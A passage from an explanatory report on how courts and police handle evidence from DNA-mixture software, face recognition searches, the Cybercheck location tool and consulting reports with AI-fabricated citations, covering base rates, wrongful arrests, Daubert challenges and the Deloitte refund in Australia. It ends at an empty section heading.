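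The best argument from opponents of source code disclosure is that people find errors by testing software, not by reading its code. They cite a paper by STRmix's developers, who knew of no coding error that anyone had discovered by reading code. In the developers' experience, testing first shows odd behavior, and the code then explains it. An international commission of forensic geneticists advised in 2016 that examining source code was not useful in court, because rigorous validation should reveal errors. Courts in Ohio and Virginia had accepted TrueAllele without the code after hearing experts from both sides.

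But testing can reveal errors only in the conditions tested, and a defendant's sample may fall outside them. The prosecutors' own example is New York City's in-house program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, which contained a routine that its documentation left out. Testing revealed the routine, but investigators needed the code to confirm it. The prosecutors call the routine minor and stress that the city's laboratory still stands by the program. The Kings County Supreme Court excluded the program's results in 2015 and again in 2017, but a federal appeals court upheld their use in 2020.

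Code review can show what a program assumes, which helps an expert decide what to test. A protective order allows the review without making the code public. Code review would not have settled the dispute over the California bag, where the two programs' results differed because of data and assumptions.

### What courts admit, and what defenders can challenge

Judges have mostly admitted evidence from the software. In *The People v. John Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022), writing for New York's highest court, upheld a trial judge's finding that scientists generally accept TrueAllele's approach, including its use of very low peaks. According to STRmix, a judge in a federal robbery case in New York noted that courts had "overwhelmingly admitted" STRmix testimony. Defendants still object. In *The People of the State of New York v. Edward Holley*, a murder case set for trial in March 2025, Kim had to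 rule on a request to exclude TrueAllele's results or hold a hearing on them. General acceptance doesn't show that a laboratory has validated the program for data like its own, which was the issue that decided Hillary's case.

The number of favorable rulings may also make the software look more reliable than it is. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024), 17 people who work in or with US public defense described their attempts to challenge forensic software, including DNA programs and face recognition. Several had seen prosecutors or companies withdraw the evidence once a judge allowed the defense to examine the tool closely. If this is common, the cases in which the software was most open to challenge often end without a ruling against it.

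The participants also described judges and jurors as uncritical of such software. Jin and Salehi did not interview judges or jurors, however, and defenders may best remember the cases in which their objections failed. The defenders' account of their own resources is harder to dismiss. They relied heavily on outside experts to work out which records to request and to find flaws in the results, but had trouble finding experts who were available and willing, and paying them. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended caseload. A lawyer with too many cases and no expert may never learn that rerunning the software with a different threshold would have changed the likelihood ratio.

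## Face recognition candidates reported as identifications

A police face recognition search returns a list of people who look like someone in a picture. An analyst or detective picks one of them, and that person may appear as a "match" in the warrant application. A DNA-mixture program, by contrast, returns a likelihood ratio, which has a definite meaning even when analysts dispute its size.

### What a search returns

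An analyst uploads a picture of the unknown person (the probe image), often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a string of numbers and compares it with every photo in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots and driver's license photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software lists the photos with the highest scores.

The score measures how similar two strings of numbers are, on a scale the developer chose. Some systems show it as a percentage. In the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a wrongful-arrest complaint, the lawyers point out that a score of 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance that two photos show the same person. Calculating that chance requires knowing how often innocent people in the gallery score as high and how likely the gallery is to contain the culprit.

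NIST (2021) distinguishes two kinds of search in its tests of face recognition software. In identification mode, the operator sets a threshold and the software returns only photos that score above it, so a search can return nothing. Investigation mode has no threshold, so the software always returns its best candidates, even when the culprit's photo is not in the gallery and every candidate is wrong.

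### Ten lookalikes and one culprit

Suppose police search a gallery of one million people, using a threshold that an innocent person's photo passes once in 100,000 comparisons. On average, the search flags ten innocent people. If the culprit is in the gallery and the software flags him too, the list has 11 names, and a name picked at random has about a 9 percent chance of being his. The chance is this low because, as in the pistol calculation, the likelihood ratio is high (100,000) but each person's prior chance was only one in a million.

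The share of flagged people who are culprits is lower if the culprit may be missing from the gallery. With an even chance that he is in it, searches like this one flag an average of 0.5 culprits and 10 innocent people, so about 5 percent of the people they flag are culprits.

| Innocent people flagged per search, on average | Share of flagged people who are culprits, if the culprit is always in the gallery | Same, if he is there half the time |
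|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The best software comes close to the last row when the photos are good. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from NEC, a Japanese developer, missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found, at a false positive identification rate of 0.001. That rate is per search, so only one search in 1,000 for somebody absent from the gallery flagged anyone. An officer who took it for a rate per comparison would expect 1,000 false alarms from each search of a gallery of a million.

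Developers have improved their systems since then. In August 2026, the French company Idemia announced that it ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) repeats the company's account, which gives no error rates for those searches.

But a detective can't assume these figures apply to a blurry, half-hidden face. A poor probe image lowers the culprit's score, so a strict threshold may return nobody, and dropping the threshold removes the protection behind the last row. In 2019 NIST reported that for at least 5 percent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to tell true matches from false ones. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) that nobody had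 independently tested the technology as police typically use it, with surveillance images and an officer choosing from the list, so nobody knows which row of the table applies to a real search.

Analysts don't pick at random, and choosing the most similar face probably does better than 1 in 11. It's hard to say by how much, because everyone on the list was selected for resembling the culprit. According to the Dillon complaint, professional face examiners have averaged an error rate of about 30 percent on simulated search tasks.

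### How "93% match" reached a judge

Robert Dillon's lawsuit describes every stage in the handling of one face recognition result, from search to arrest. This is Dillon's account, and some of it rests on his lawyers' belief about emails and images they had not yet obtained.

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A police officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. James Walters, a sergeant at the county sheriff's office, searched for the man's face in a statewide gallery that held more than 38 million images in 2022. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that Walters had reported Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away, as "a 93% match on facial features". Dillon's lawyers believe that Walters didn't mention how many other candidates the search had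 returned, how they had scored, or how poor the picture was.

Another officer then showed the restaurant's manager six photos. She had seen the man that night but had been too busy to follow what he said to the girl. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure.

A witness's choice normally counts as separate evidence, but here the face recognition search had already selected Dillon because he resembled the culprit. Police choose the other photos in a lineup to resemble the suspect, so Dillon was likely to look most like the man the witness remembered, whether or not he was guilty.

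Such a lineup adds little, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a witness would pick the true culprit 80 percent of the time, and an innocent suspect whom police found through, say, a license plate 10 percent of the time. Her choice then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which would raise a 9 percent chance of guilt to 44 percent. If she would pick an innocent lookalike found through face recognition 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.3, and the chance rises only to 12 percent.

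O'Connell's warrant application cited the 93 percent match and added that the manager had chosen the same man. To a judge, these look like two findings that agree. According to the complaint, O'Connell left out that license plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county, that the manager had called the culprit a regular customer, and that Dillon had denied everything by phone and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A judge signed the warrant on August 1, 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and months under prosecution before the case collapsed.

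### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Robert Williams was arrested in Detroit in January 2020 for stealing watches from a Shinola store in 2018. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state police, had picked him out of hundreds of face recognition candidates. In a 2023 deposition, she explained that she "loved" his facial hair pattern, the thickness of his lips and the visible whites of his eyes. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the search had matched his expired driver's license photo. The detective put Williams's current license photo in a six-person lineup and showed it to a security consultant for Shinola, who picked him although she had not witnessed the theft. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. He had been driving home from work outside the city when the theft took place.

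His lawyers also cite a remark by the police chief at the time that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. His figure is not far from the 91 percent in the example with ten lookalikes, though he was not reporting a measurement.

Detroit settled in June 2024, paying $300,000 without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full agreement, whose rules cover each stage at which Dillon's case went wrong:

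- **The search.** Police may run one only for violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, which would rule out an ordinary watch theft. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on the lead.
- **The report.** It must show the probe image with any edits and list its defects. It must also warn that a result is always false if the suspect's photo is not in the database.
- **The lineup.** A supervisor must first confirm independent evidence against the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect's.
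- **The arrest.** A search result plus a lineup choice is not enough. Officers need further independent evidence, such as DNA or phone records, and written approval from two commanders.
- **Disclosure.** Officers must attach the report to any warrant request and give it to prosecutors if they file charges.

The agreement also bars officers from putting an image that came from face recognition into a lineup. That rule alone might not have prevented Williams's arrest, since the detective used a different photo of him, but the requirement for independent evidence would have, because police had none.

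The report form has a field for how many images the search returned but none for where the chosen person ranked. It also has a field for how many other photos of that person are in the database. This is useful because a match looks weaker if the software picked out an old photo of a man and passed over two newer ones.

None of the wrongful arrests that the ACLU of Florida had listed by June 2026 happened in Detroit after its settlement. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because Detroit had only three known cases before the settlement and such cases can take years to become public. For example, Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, arrested in 2021, and the public learned of it in 2026.

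### What police wrote in their reports

The Washington Post's reporters found 75 police departments that used face recognition and got records of resulting arrests from 40. Records from 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated the face recognition results. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly against their own policies. Police described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match" in one report, and wrote in another that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a thief. The 23 departments kept good records and were willing to share them, so they aren't a random sample, and 15 in 23 can't be read as a national rate.

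In the case of Christopher Gatlin, police ran face recognition on a masked, hooded face from a blurry video of an assault near St. Louis. The victim had a brain injury and told detectives he remembered very little. He first discarded Gatlin's photo and pointed to another man, but chose Gatlin after a detective urged him to picture the men in a stocking cap. In the complaint, police wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the case.

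Even a correct match doesn't show that the person committed a crime. The software correctly recognized Jason Vernau in footage from a Miami bank, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate check.

More wrongful arrests have come to light since the Post's investigation:

| Person | What happened |
|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | US marshals arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025, at gunpoint while she was babysitting, for police in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent about six months in jail and sued for $10 million in 2026. |
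| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville's sheriff's office had him extradited from North Carolina over a car theft and held him for nearly three months. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 over a bad check. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. |

Lipps's story is in TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The Jacksonville sheriff's office, which ran the Dillon search, also arrested an innocent father. Payne (2026) calls him "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

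The Post had already found four uncorroborated arrests in Florence, where the local prosecutor defended letting officers use "common sense". On November 6, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable.

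### What the "investigative lead" label does

Police departments usually call a face recognition search result an *investigative lead*, meaning a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them. The rule protects suspects if officers follow it. The ACLU of Maryland notes that Detroit's police adopted the phrase in 2019, along with a warning in capitals that the result was not a positive identification. In February 2023, with a search result and a lineup as evidence, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, for a carjacking by a woman who was not visibly pregnant.

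The 2019 wording called for further investigation but did not rule out a lineup as that investigation. Jacksonville Beach's policy had the same gap. It described results as "strictly investigative leads" and, according to the Dillon complaint, did not specify what evidence an officer needed before asking for a warrant.

The label can also keep the search out of court. If the result is only a lead, police can treat it as something other than evidence and leave it out of their reports. Prosecutors then present the eyewitness instead of the software, and the judge never holds a reliability hearing like those on STRmix and TrueAllele. The jury may hear a confident witness without learning that a program first chose the man she picked. Even if a police officer or other lay witness tells the jury about the search, the judge may not hold a hearing, because the usual reliability tests apply to expert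 evidence.

Willie Allen Lynch was arrested in Jacksonville after a $50 drug sale in 2015. Face recognition software had given a low level of confidence in the match, but an analyst sent officers his photo and criminal record and presented him as the likely culprit. Lynch tried to challenge the face recognition search, but courts denied him the records he wanted for his defense. In a Cleveland murder case, police asked for a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home without telling the judge that face recognition had led them to him. The trial judge suppressed what they found, and prosecutors appealed.

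The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert* (2025) compares a face search to an anonymous informant, whose word alone can't justify a warrant. The comparison is fair, and if anything a search is easier to check, because an expert can rerun it years later as long as police kept the probe image, the candidate list and the software version.

### The police case and the rules so far

Police credit face recognition with solving difficult cases, and the claim is partly justified. A search that cuts a million possible suspects to 11 leaves few enough for detectives to check every alibi. After the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, federal investigators combined face recognition with phone location data and social media posts, in an investigation that led to more than 1,200 convictions. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames police practice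 for the arrests in the Post's investigation. That is mostly right, since checking for an alibi or a tattoo would have cleared most of the people arrested. The known wrongful arrests are also few compared with the 8,000 searches a month in Florida's system alone, though police seldom disclose enough for anyone to count the unknown ones.

The software can also be at fault. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men, and seven of the eight wrongly arrested people in the Post's count were Black. The most accurate programs now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, but a department may not use one.

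By the ACLU of Florida's count in June 2026, at least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, had banned police use of face recognition, while Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana had restricted it. Indiana, like Detroit, forbids arrests based only on a search result and a photo lineup. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) tells departments in its model policy that a search does not by itself establish probable cause. In January 2025, the Post counted only seven states with laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose a search. Detroit must disclose searches under the settlement, which the court can enforce until June 2028.

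## Cybercheck and accuracy figures that nobody could check

Cybercheck is a program that American police bought to place suspects at crime scenes. Its reports gave a location and an accuracy percentage, and its creator, Adam Mosher, vouched for both in court. Experts had almost nothing with which to repeat its analysis, whereas they can repeat a face recognition search years later if police keep the photo and the list of candidates.

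### What the police bought

Mosher's Canadian company, Global Intelligence, sold the service for as little as $309 a case, according to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). Mosher testified that an investigator typed the basic details of a case into a portal, and that more than 700 algorithms then searched public data and wrote the report without human help.

The program first built a "cyber profile" of the names, email addresses, phone numbers and other online identifiers that it attributed to one person. It then looked for wireless devices that the profile had contacted. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Black* (2024), Mosher told a jury that smartphone apps constantly try to connect to open wireless sources at physical locations, so an attempted connection shows where the person was. He said this worked even for prepaid phones with no registered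 subscriber.

Each step can go wrong, since the email address may belong to somebody else and another person may be carrying the phone. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company where Mosher had taken more than a dozen courses, objected more basically that the data Cybercheck would need is not public. To learn when a device contacted a network, an analyst must intercept the signal or get into the device or the network's logs. When Wired asked how Cybercheck learned this, often years after the event, the company answered that there was "no specific single source of information".

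NBC News reported in a 2024 article, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, that Mosher put Cybercheck's accuracy above 90 percent. He testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had used it for about 24,000 searches. A 2023 New York court decision, citing prosecutors, gave nearly 8,000 cases and nearly 300 agencies. Searches and cases are different measures, but the number of agencies that had used it should not have fallen.

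### The wrong date and the missing printer

On August 2, 2020, gunmen in Akron, Ohio, fired on a car in a driveway and killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. Detectives came to suspect Phillip Mendoza, but location data from Sprint and Google did not put him at the scene. In August 2022, a three-page Cybercheck report placed him there, giving an accuracy of 93.13 percent for its claim that his cyber profile had contacted two wireless devices near the address after 9 pm.

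Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report was about the wrong day. A police employee had apparently asked about August 20 instead of August 2. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the correct date. Everything else was the same, including the two devices, the time of day and the 93.13 percent figure.

The company stands by both reports. An employee told Wired that finding one person's profile and device in the same place on two different days was "not uncommon". That could be true of a man who often visits an address, but it doesn't explain why he would arrive at the same time and stay equally long 18 days apart, or why another day's data would yield the same score to two decimal places. A simpler explanation is that the date made no difference to the result. In that case, the program would have placed Mendoza there on any date the police entered, and the corrected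 report was no evidence of where he was on August 2.

Prosecutors dropped the Cybercheck evidence, and Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024. His plea doesn't show that the report was reliable, because a program that ignores the date will still be right when the defendant is guilty.

In Midland County, Texas, deputies investigating a 2021 murder suspected the victim's ex-boyfriend, Sergio Cerna, who had sent her threatening texts, but they could not place him near the field where her burned body lay. Cybercheck reported that his profile had contacted a LaserJet printer near the scene on the day the body turned up, and gave the accuracy as 97.25 percent. By the time a judge held a hearing on the evidence in January 2024, nobody could find the printer. It may have been thrown away, so its absence doesn't show that the report was false. But the company had no stored copy of the contact, so there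 was nothing left to examine. The prosecutor, Lisa Borden, withdrew the evidence, and a jury convicted Cerna without it.

### One mistake in 2,900 searches

At the 2022 murder trial of Adarus Black in Akron, Mosher testified that Cybercheck had run about 1,900 searches for past locations and 1,000 for current ones since January 2021. He said the person had turned out to be somewhere else only once.

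That is an error rate of 0.03 percent, which doesn't fit the percentages in the company's own reports. If a typical report had a score of 93.13 percent, and the score meant the chance that the location was right, then about 199 of 2,900 locations should have been wrong:

2,900 × (1 − 0.9313) ≈ 199

Even at 98.2 percent, the figure Mosher gave in another Akron case, about 52 should have been wrong. So either the scores were far too low for a program that almost never failed, or Mosher's count missed most of the mistakes. The second is much more likely. Police usually ask where a suspect was two years ago because they don't know, so they can seldom tell the company that its answer was wrong. FBI hair examiner Michael Malone's tally of 10,000 comparisons had the same defect.

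Some clients found mistakes. The Ohio Bureau of Criminal Investigation, which paid $30,000 for a trial contract, served a warrant on an email provider about an account that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect. The provider answered that the address had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, the program linked a murder suspect to a router at a particular house, but a resident who had lived there for more than 20 years told detectives there had never been a router by that name. An analyst at the Mississippi Bureau of Investigation wrote that the "suspects" Cybercheck supplied in a missing-child case were "completely false". The sheriff's office in Yakima County, Washington, stopped using the service.

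These complaints don't prove that Mosher's count was false when he gave it. The Ohio bureau, for instance, signed its contract nine months later. The complaints also can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they came to light when reporters asked for them. Aurora's police called Cybercheck "beneficial" in two of five cases. In South Elgin, Illinois, Cybercheck told police that an abducted girl and her mother were in Oregon, and police later learned that the two had lived there. But the report came with no supporting evidence, so the sergeant could not use it to get a search warrant.

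### What "93.13 percent accurate" could have meant

A percentage has to be a percentage of something, and this one could have described several different things.

| Possible meaning | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The email addresses and accounts belong to Mendoza | Account records from the providers |
| His phone contacted those two devices that night | Logs from the phone or the devices |
| He was at the address at that time | Trials on people whose whereabouts researchers already know |
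| 93.13% of similar reports have proved right | A list of past reports with verified outcomes |

The jury needs the third, which depends on the first two and on Mendoza having his own phone with him.

Even a true accuracy rate could have been worthless. Suppose police submit 100 suspects, 93 of whom really were at the scene, and a program answers "yes" every time. It will be 93 percent accurate, but its false positive rate will be 100 percent and its likelihood ratio will be 1, meaning that its answers are no evidence of who was there. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the program on people who were somewhere else. They could recruit 200 volunteers to carry location trackers, send half of them to a given street, and ask Cybercheck about all 200. If it placed 95 of those 100 on the street, along with 5 of the 100 who were elsewhere, its likelihood ratio would be 19.

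Estimating an accuracy rate near 93 percent to within one percentage point takes about 2,500 test cases. Estimating it to within a hundredth of a point, as two decimal places imply, takes about 25 million. A statistical model can properly output a score with many digits, but somebody still has to check the scores against outcomes.

At an October 2023 hearing, Mosher testified that the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed Cybercheck, although he had said at an earlier hearing that nobody had. The judge ordered him to produce the study. According to the NBC article in the AI Incident Database, he sent a 47-page document from 2019 that appears to be a set of instructions for the software, with no reviewers or findings. The university said it had a research contract with the company but had not created the document, and that the research was never peer-reviewed.

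By contrast, the measured error rates for fingerprint examiners come from published counts, so critics can recalculate them and argue about the inconclusive answers.

### No record of the sources

Mosher testified in several courts that Cybercheck does not record where its data come from, how it connects them, or how it calculates its accuracy figures. It kept only the data it classed as relevant, which went into the report. It used contradictory information, such as a sign that an email address belonged to someone else, in the score and then discarded it. This is a severe form of hidden uncertainty, because even the witness could not retrieve the discarded information.

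Mosher gave the volume of data as his reason, telling the Texas court, "It's zettabytes of data." A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes, more than anyone could store for a murder trial. But the search in one Akron case went through 1.1 petabytes, about a millionth of a zettabyte. A useful record would be much smaller still, listing the pages and device contacts that affected the result, with a saved copy of each, its collection time and its weight in the score. DNA laboratories keep the instrument's data file, so the developers of STRmix and TrueAllele could rerun the disputed California sample.

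He also argued that records were unnecessary because a skilled investigator could find the same public information and "come up with the exact same results". However, in the case with the 98.2 percent figure, the defense's forensic experts could not find the social media accounts that the report cited. Accounts can be deleted, which is a good reason to save copies. Global Intelligence told Wired that police work with analysts who manually replicate its findings, and that prosecutions go ahead only on evidence that agencies have verified. But the Mendoza report reached a murder case with the wrong date on it.

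### How defense lawyers exposed it

Malarcik and other defense lawyers began by asking for the software. In *State v. Rankin* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2024), the defense requested the code and the data behind the Cybercheck report's accuracy values. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand them over, but they replied that they did not have the algorithms and could not get them. The judge tried to reproduce the report's findings on Google, then excluded the evidence. The appeals court reversed because judges may not investigate the facts themselves.

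A week earlier, in *State v. Carr* (2024), the same Ohio Court of Appeals had reversed another exclusion of Cybercheck evidence, though neither ruling endorsed the software. Mosher had testified in *Carr* that he would not "blindly send" his software to the defense even under a protective order, though in another case he had offered to spend days showing experts how it worked. The appeals court thought excluding the evidence after 48 hours was too severe. The defendants had not subpoenaed Mosher or asked for a hearing on reliability. The court left open whether a company that serves only law enforcement counts as an arm of the state, which might oblige prosecutors to produce its software.

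Malarcik told Wired that experts in a separate case saw a couple of hundred lines of code that searched public websites. Mosher had testified that there were a million lines. The company did not answer Wired's questions about this.

In April 2023, Mosher told the court in a Colorado case over child sexual abuse images that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. An investigator for defense attorney Eric Zale contacted the Canadian authorities and found that in one case the defendant had pleaded guilty on the first day and Mosher had never testified, and that in the other nobody had been charged. The Colorado prosecutors dropped their case that August without giving a reason in the filing. Two months after the Colorado hearing, Mosher told an Ohio court that he had testified 13 times.

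Global Intelligence did not dispute that he had cited the two cases. It said he felt he needed to list all his involvement with courts, including statements to investigators. Brian Stano, a prosecutor in Summit County, which includes Akron, called the matter "more of a lost-in-translation issue" than an impropriety.

When prosecutors stopped using the evidence, it was usually because they faced a *Daubert* hearing, at which a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury. Cybercheck had faced only one by October 2024, the Texas hearing, and Borden withdrew the report before the defense could cross-examine Mosher. In Mendoza's case, prosecutors withdrew the report two days before the hearing, and they later withdrew reports in three more cases against four men. However, a New York judge barred the evidence in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable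 or well accepted.

Withdrawing the evidence protected the defendant in that case but left no ruling for later courts to follow. Public defenders Jin and Salehi interviewed had described the same pattern with other forensic software.

### The trials where nobody objected

Two Akron juries heard Cybercheck evidence without a challenge from the defense, and both convicted. At Black's trial, Mosher's report placed Black and the alleged driver together at a party, then at the scene of the shooting, then back at the party, as prosecutors argued. Because Black's lawyer had not objected, the Ohio Court of Appeals would reverse only if the testimony had changed the outcome. The court assumed "without deciding" that the testimony was improper, pointed to the other evidence, including Black's 19 months on the run, and upheld the conviction in March 2024. It had upheld the other conviction in December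 2023, in *State v. Mahdi*.

Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the Summit County prosecutor, defends the trials by saying that Cybercheck found things detectives had also found. "Those things matched," he told Wired. The match is not reassuring, because the program did not work independently. The police supplied the suspect, the place and the time, and in Mendoza's case the program's output matched their account even though the date was wrong.

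Nobody along the way had tested the tool. Before the Ohio bureau's own cases went badly, Gessner's office asked its cybercrime unit about it, and the unit thought the technology made sense and would have loved to have it. Borden said she had been curious about a new technology and wanted to see how far it would get. This left defense lawyers to do the checking, which takes money and time because it means hiring experts and calling prosecutors in another country.

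In October 2024 the Summit County Sheriff's Office confirmed that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath, but gave no details. By then, the courts had upheld Black's and Mahdi's convictions on appeal, and Gessner's office was asking other companies whether they could provide the same kind of location evidence.

The tool had also helped start a case in New York. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that state police cited it in their 2023 complaint against Edward Holley over a murder committed 20 years earlier. Holley's lawyer said that five minutes on the internet would have shown the police the problem. Holley is the same defendant who later challenged TrueAllele's results.

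In May 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC began releasing *The Expert Witness from Uncover*, a nine-episode podcast about Cybercheck. According to a summary in Crime Writers On's *Uncover*, the host, Sam Mullins, interviews Mosher and asks why some people in the justice system still stand by the program.

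## Consultants and expert witnesses who submitted AI-written reports

Cybercheck's creator kept no record of where his program's findings came from, so nobody could check them. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report whose footnotes cited sources by page number, and several of those sources did not exist. Anyone could have discovered this by searching a library catalog, but a university researcher who knew the field was the one who noticed.

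### Deloitte's invented sources

The department hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$439,000 (US$290,000), to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consultants compared the system's computer code with the law and the department's policies, and delivered their final report on July 4, 2025. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, then alerted the press, according to Fortune (2025). The Australian Financial Review began asking questions on August 22.

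The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025), a set of emails and working papers that the department released under freedom of information law, shows what the newspaper and the department's staff found:

| Deloitte's report cited | What exists |
|---|---|
| A 2021 book on welfare law by Lisa Burton Crawford, in six footnotes | No such book |
| A 2012 journal article by Carolyn Adams | No such article |
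| A 2024 journal article by Terry Carney | An article by Carney in the same issue, with a different title |
| A quotation from "Justice Davis" in *Amato*, a case about a welfare debt | A Justice Davies, whose orders contain neither the quotation nor the paragraphs cited |
| A case number for *Amato* | The number of an unrelated migration case |

Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, which manages the government's consulting contracts. Near the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool for what the firm called publishing tasks. They pasted in their list of sources and draft citations and asked the tools to complete and format them. They also used AI to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case. Employees then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

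The client also missed the invented references. Three days before delivery, an official emailed Deloitte a list of broken footnote links under the heading of formatting issues. Most of those links belonged to real documents, so checking them would not have exposed the invented book. But the email shows that both sides still thought of the footnotes as something to tidy.

### What the firm disclosed and repaid

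Deloitte first explained that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". That evening it assured the department in writing that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the invented quotation, which was in the body of the report.

Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that its client knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the client department, disputed this in *Urgent response requested*, a bundle of released correspondence. She wrote that Deloitte had apologized promptly but had never told her department that AI was responsible, and that the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked for the final installment back, and Deloitte returned the A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of its fee.

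The corrected report of September 26 added a disclosure to its methodology sections about an AI tool for analyzing computer code, which the department had approved in advance. Deloitte's list of changes did not mention disclosing the tools that had produced the errors. A reader of the new methodology could reasonably conclude that the consultants had used AI only on the code.

In October, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologized on the firm's behalf and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). The September letter had described a review in line with company policy. The partner responsible is leaving the firm, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*.

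Nobody has shown that Deloitte's main findings were wrong. The firm stands by them, they relied heavily on code and interviews, and the department has begun acting on the urgent ones. But the corrections raise doubts about the basis for the legal claims. Deloitte proposed replacing the nonexistent book with a single real chapter in all six footnotes, though the originals had cited different pages for different points. NDTV's *Deloitte to Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found in Official Report* reports Rudge's complaint that the revised version replaced single fake references with five, six or more new ones. If a claim stays the same when its source is replaced, the source was not the reason for making it. The consultants may have known the point from experience or had no basis for it, and readers could not tell which from the footnote.

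Checking the corrections was also difficult. The department's staff checked about 140 references in the final report and marked roughly a third for review, many for small faults such as a misspelled name. One Commonwealth Ombudsman report was cited with the wrong number throughout. The staff caught this three times and marked it "Accurate" twice. Deloitte's own review, under its chief risk officer, also missed some errors, and the department replaced the report again in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

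### Other consulting reports

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a C$1.6 million report on health workers for Newfoundland and Labrador. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), the report attributed fake studies to real researchers. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that Deloitte later admitted using AI.

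More cases followed in 2026. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew a report on the business use of AI agents after GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, examined its citations. In August, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* covered allegations about several PwC reports from 2024 to 2026. GPTZero profits from such discoveries, but anyone can easily check whether a cited source exists. The KPMG report was published research, not advice that a client had paid for and would act on. Outsiders happened to check these reports, so the cases can't show how common the problem is.

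### Why a finished report looks checked

A footnote used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had looked at the source, because finding an author, title and page number took work. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and references are so regular in form that it can easily produce a plausible one. Asking it to "complete" a citation can lead it to make up the missing details.

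Suppose 95 percent of carefully checked reports have complete, well-formatted footnotes, and before AI tools, 30 percent of unchecked reports did too. Good footnotes were then about three times as likely in a checked report as in an unchecked one (0.95 / 0.30). If AI tools raise the share of unchecked reports with good footnotes to 95 percent, the ratio falls to 1, and footnotes no longer help a reader tell whether a report was checked. A reader who learned to trust them earlier may not notice the change.

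A client or judge assumes that a professor or a large firm wouldn't sign something unread. The expert may be too confident as well, and has little reason to look up the reference for a sentence they already know is true.

### Three judges, three responses

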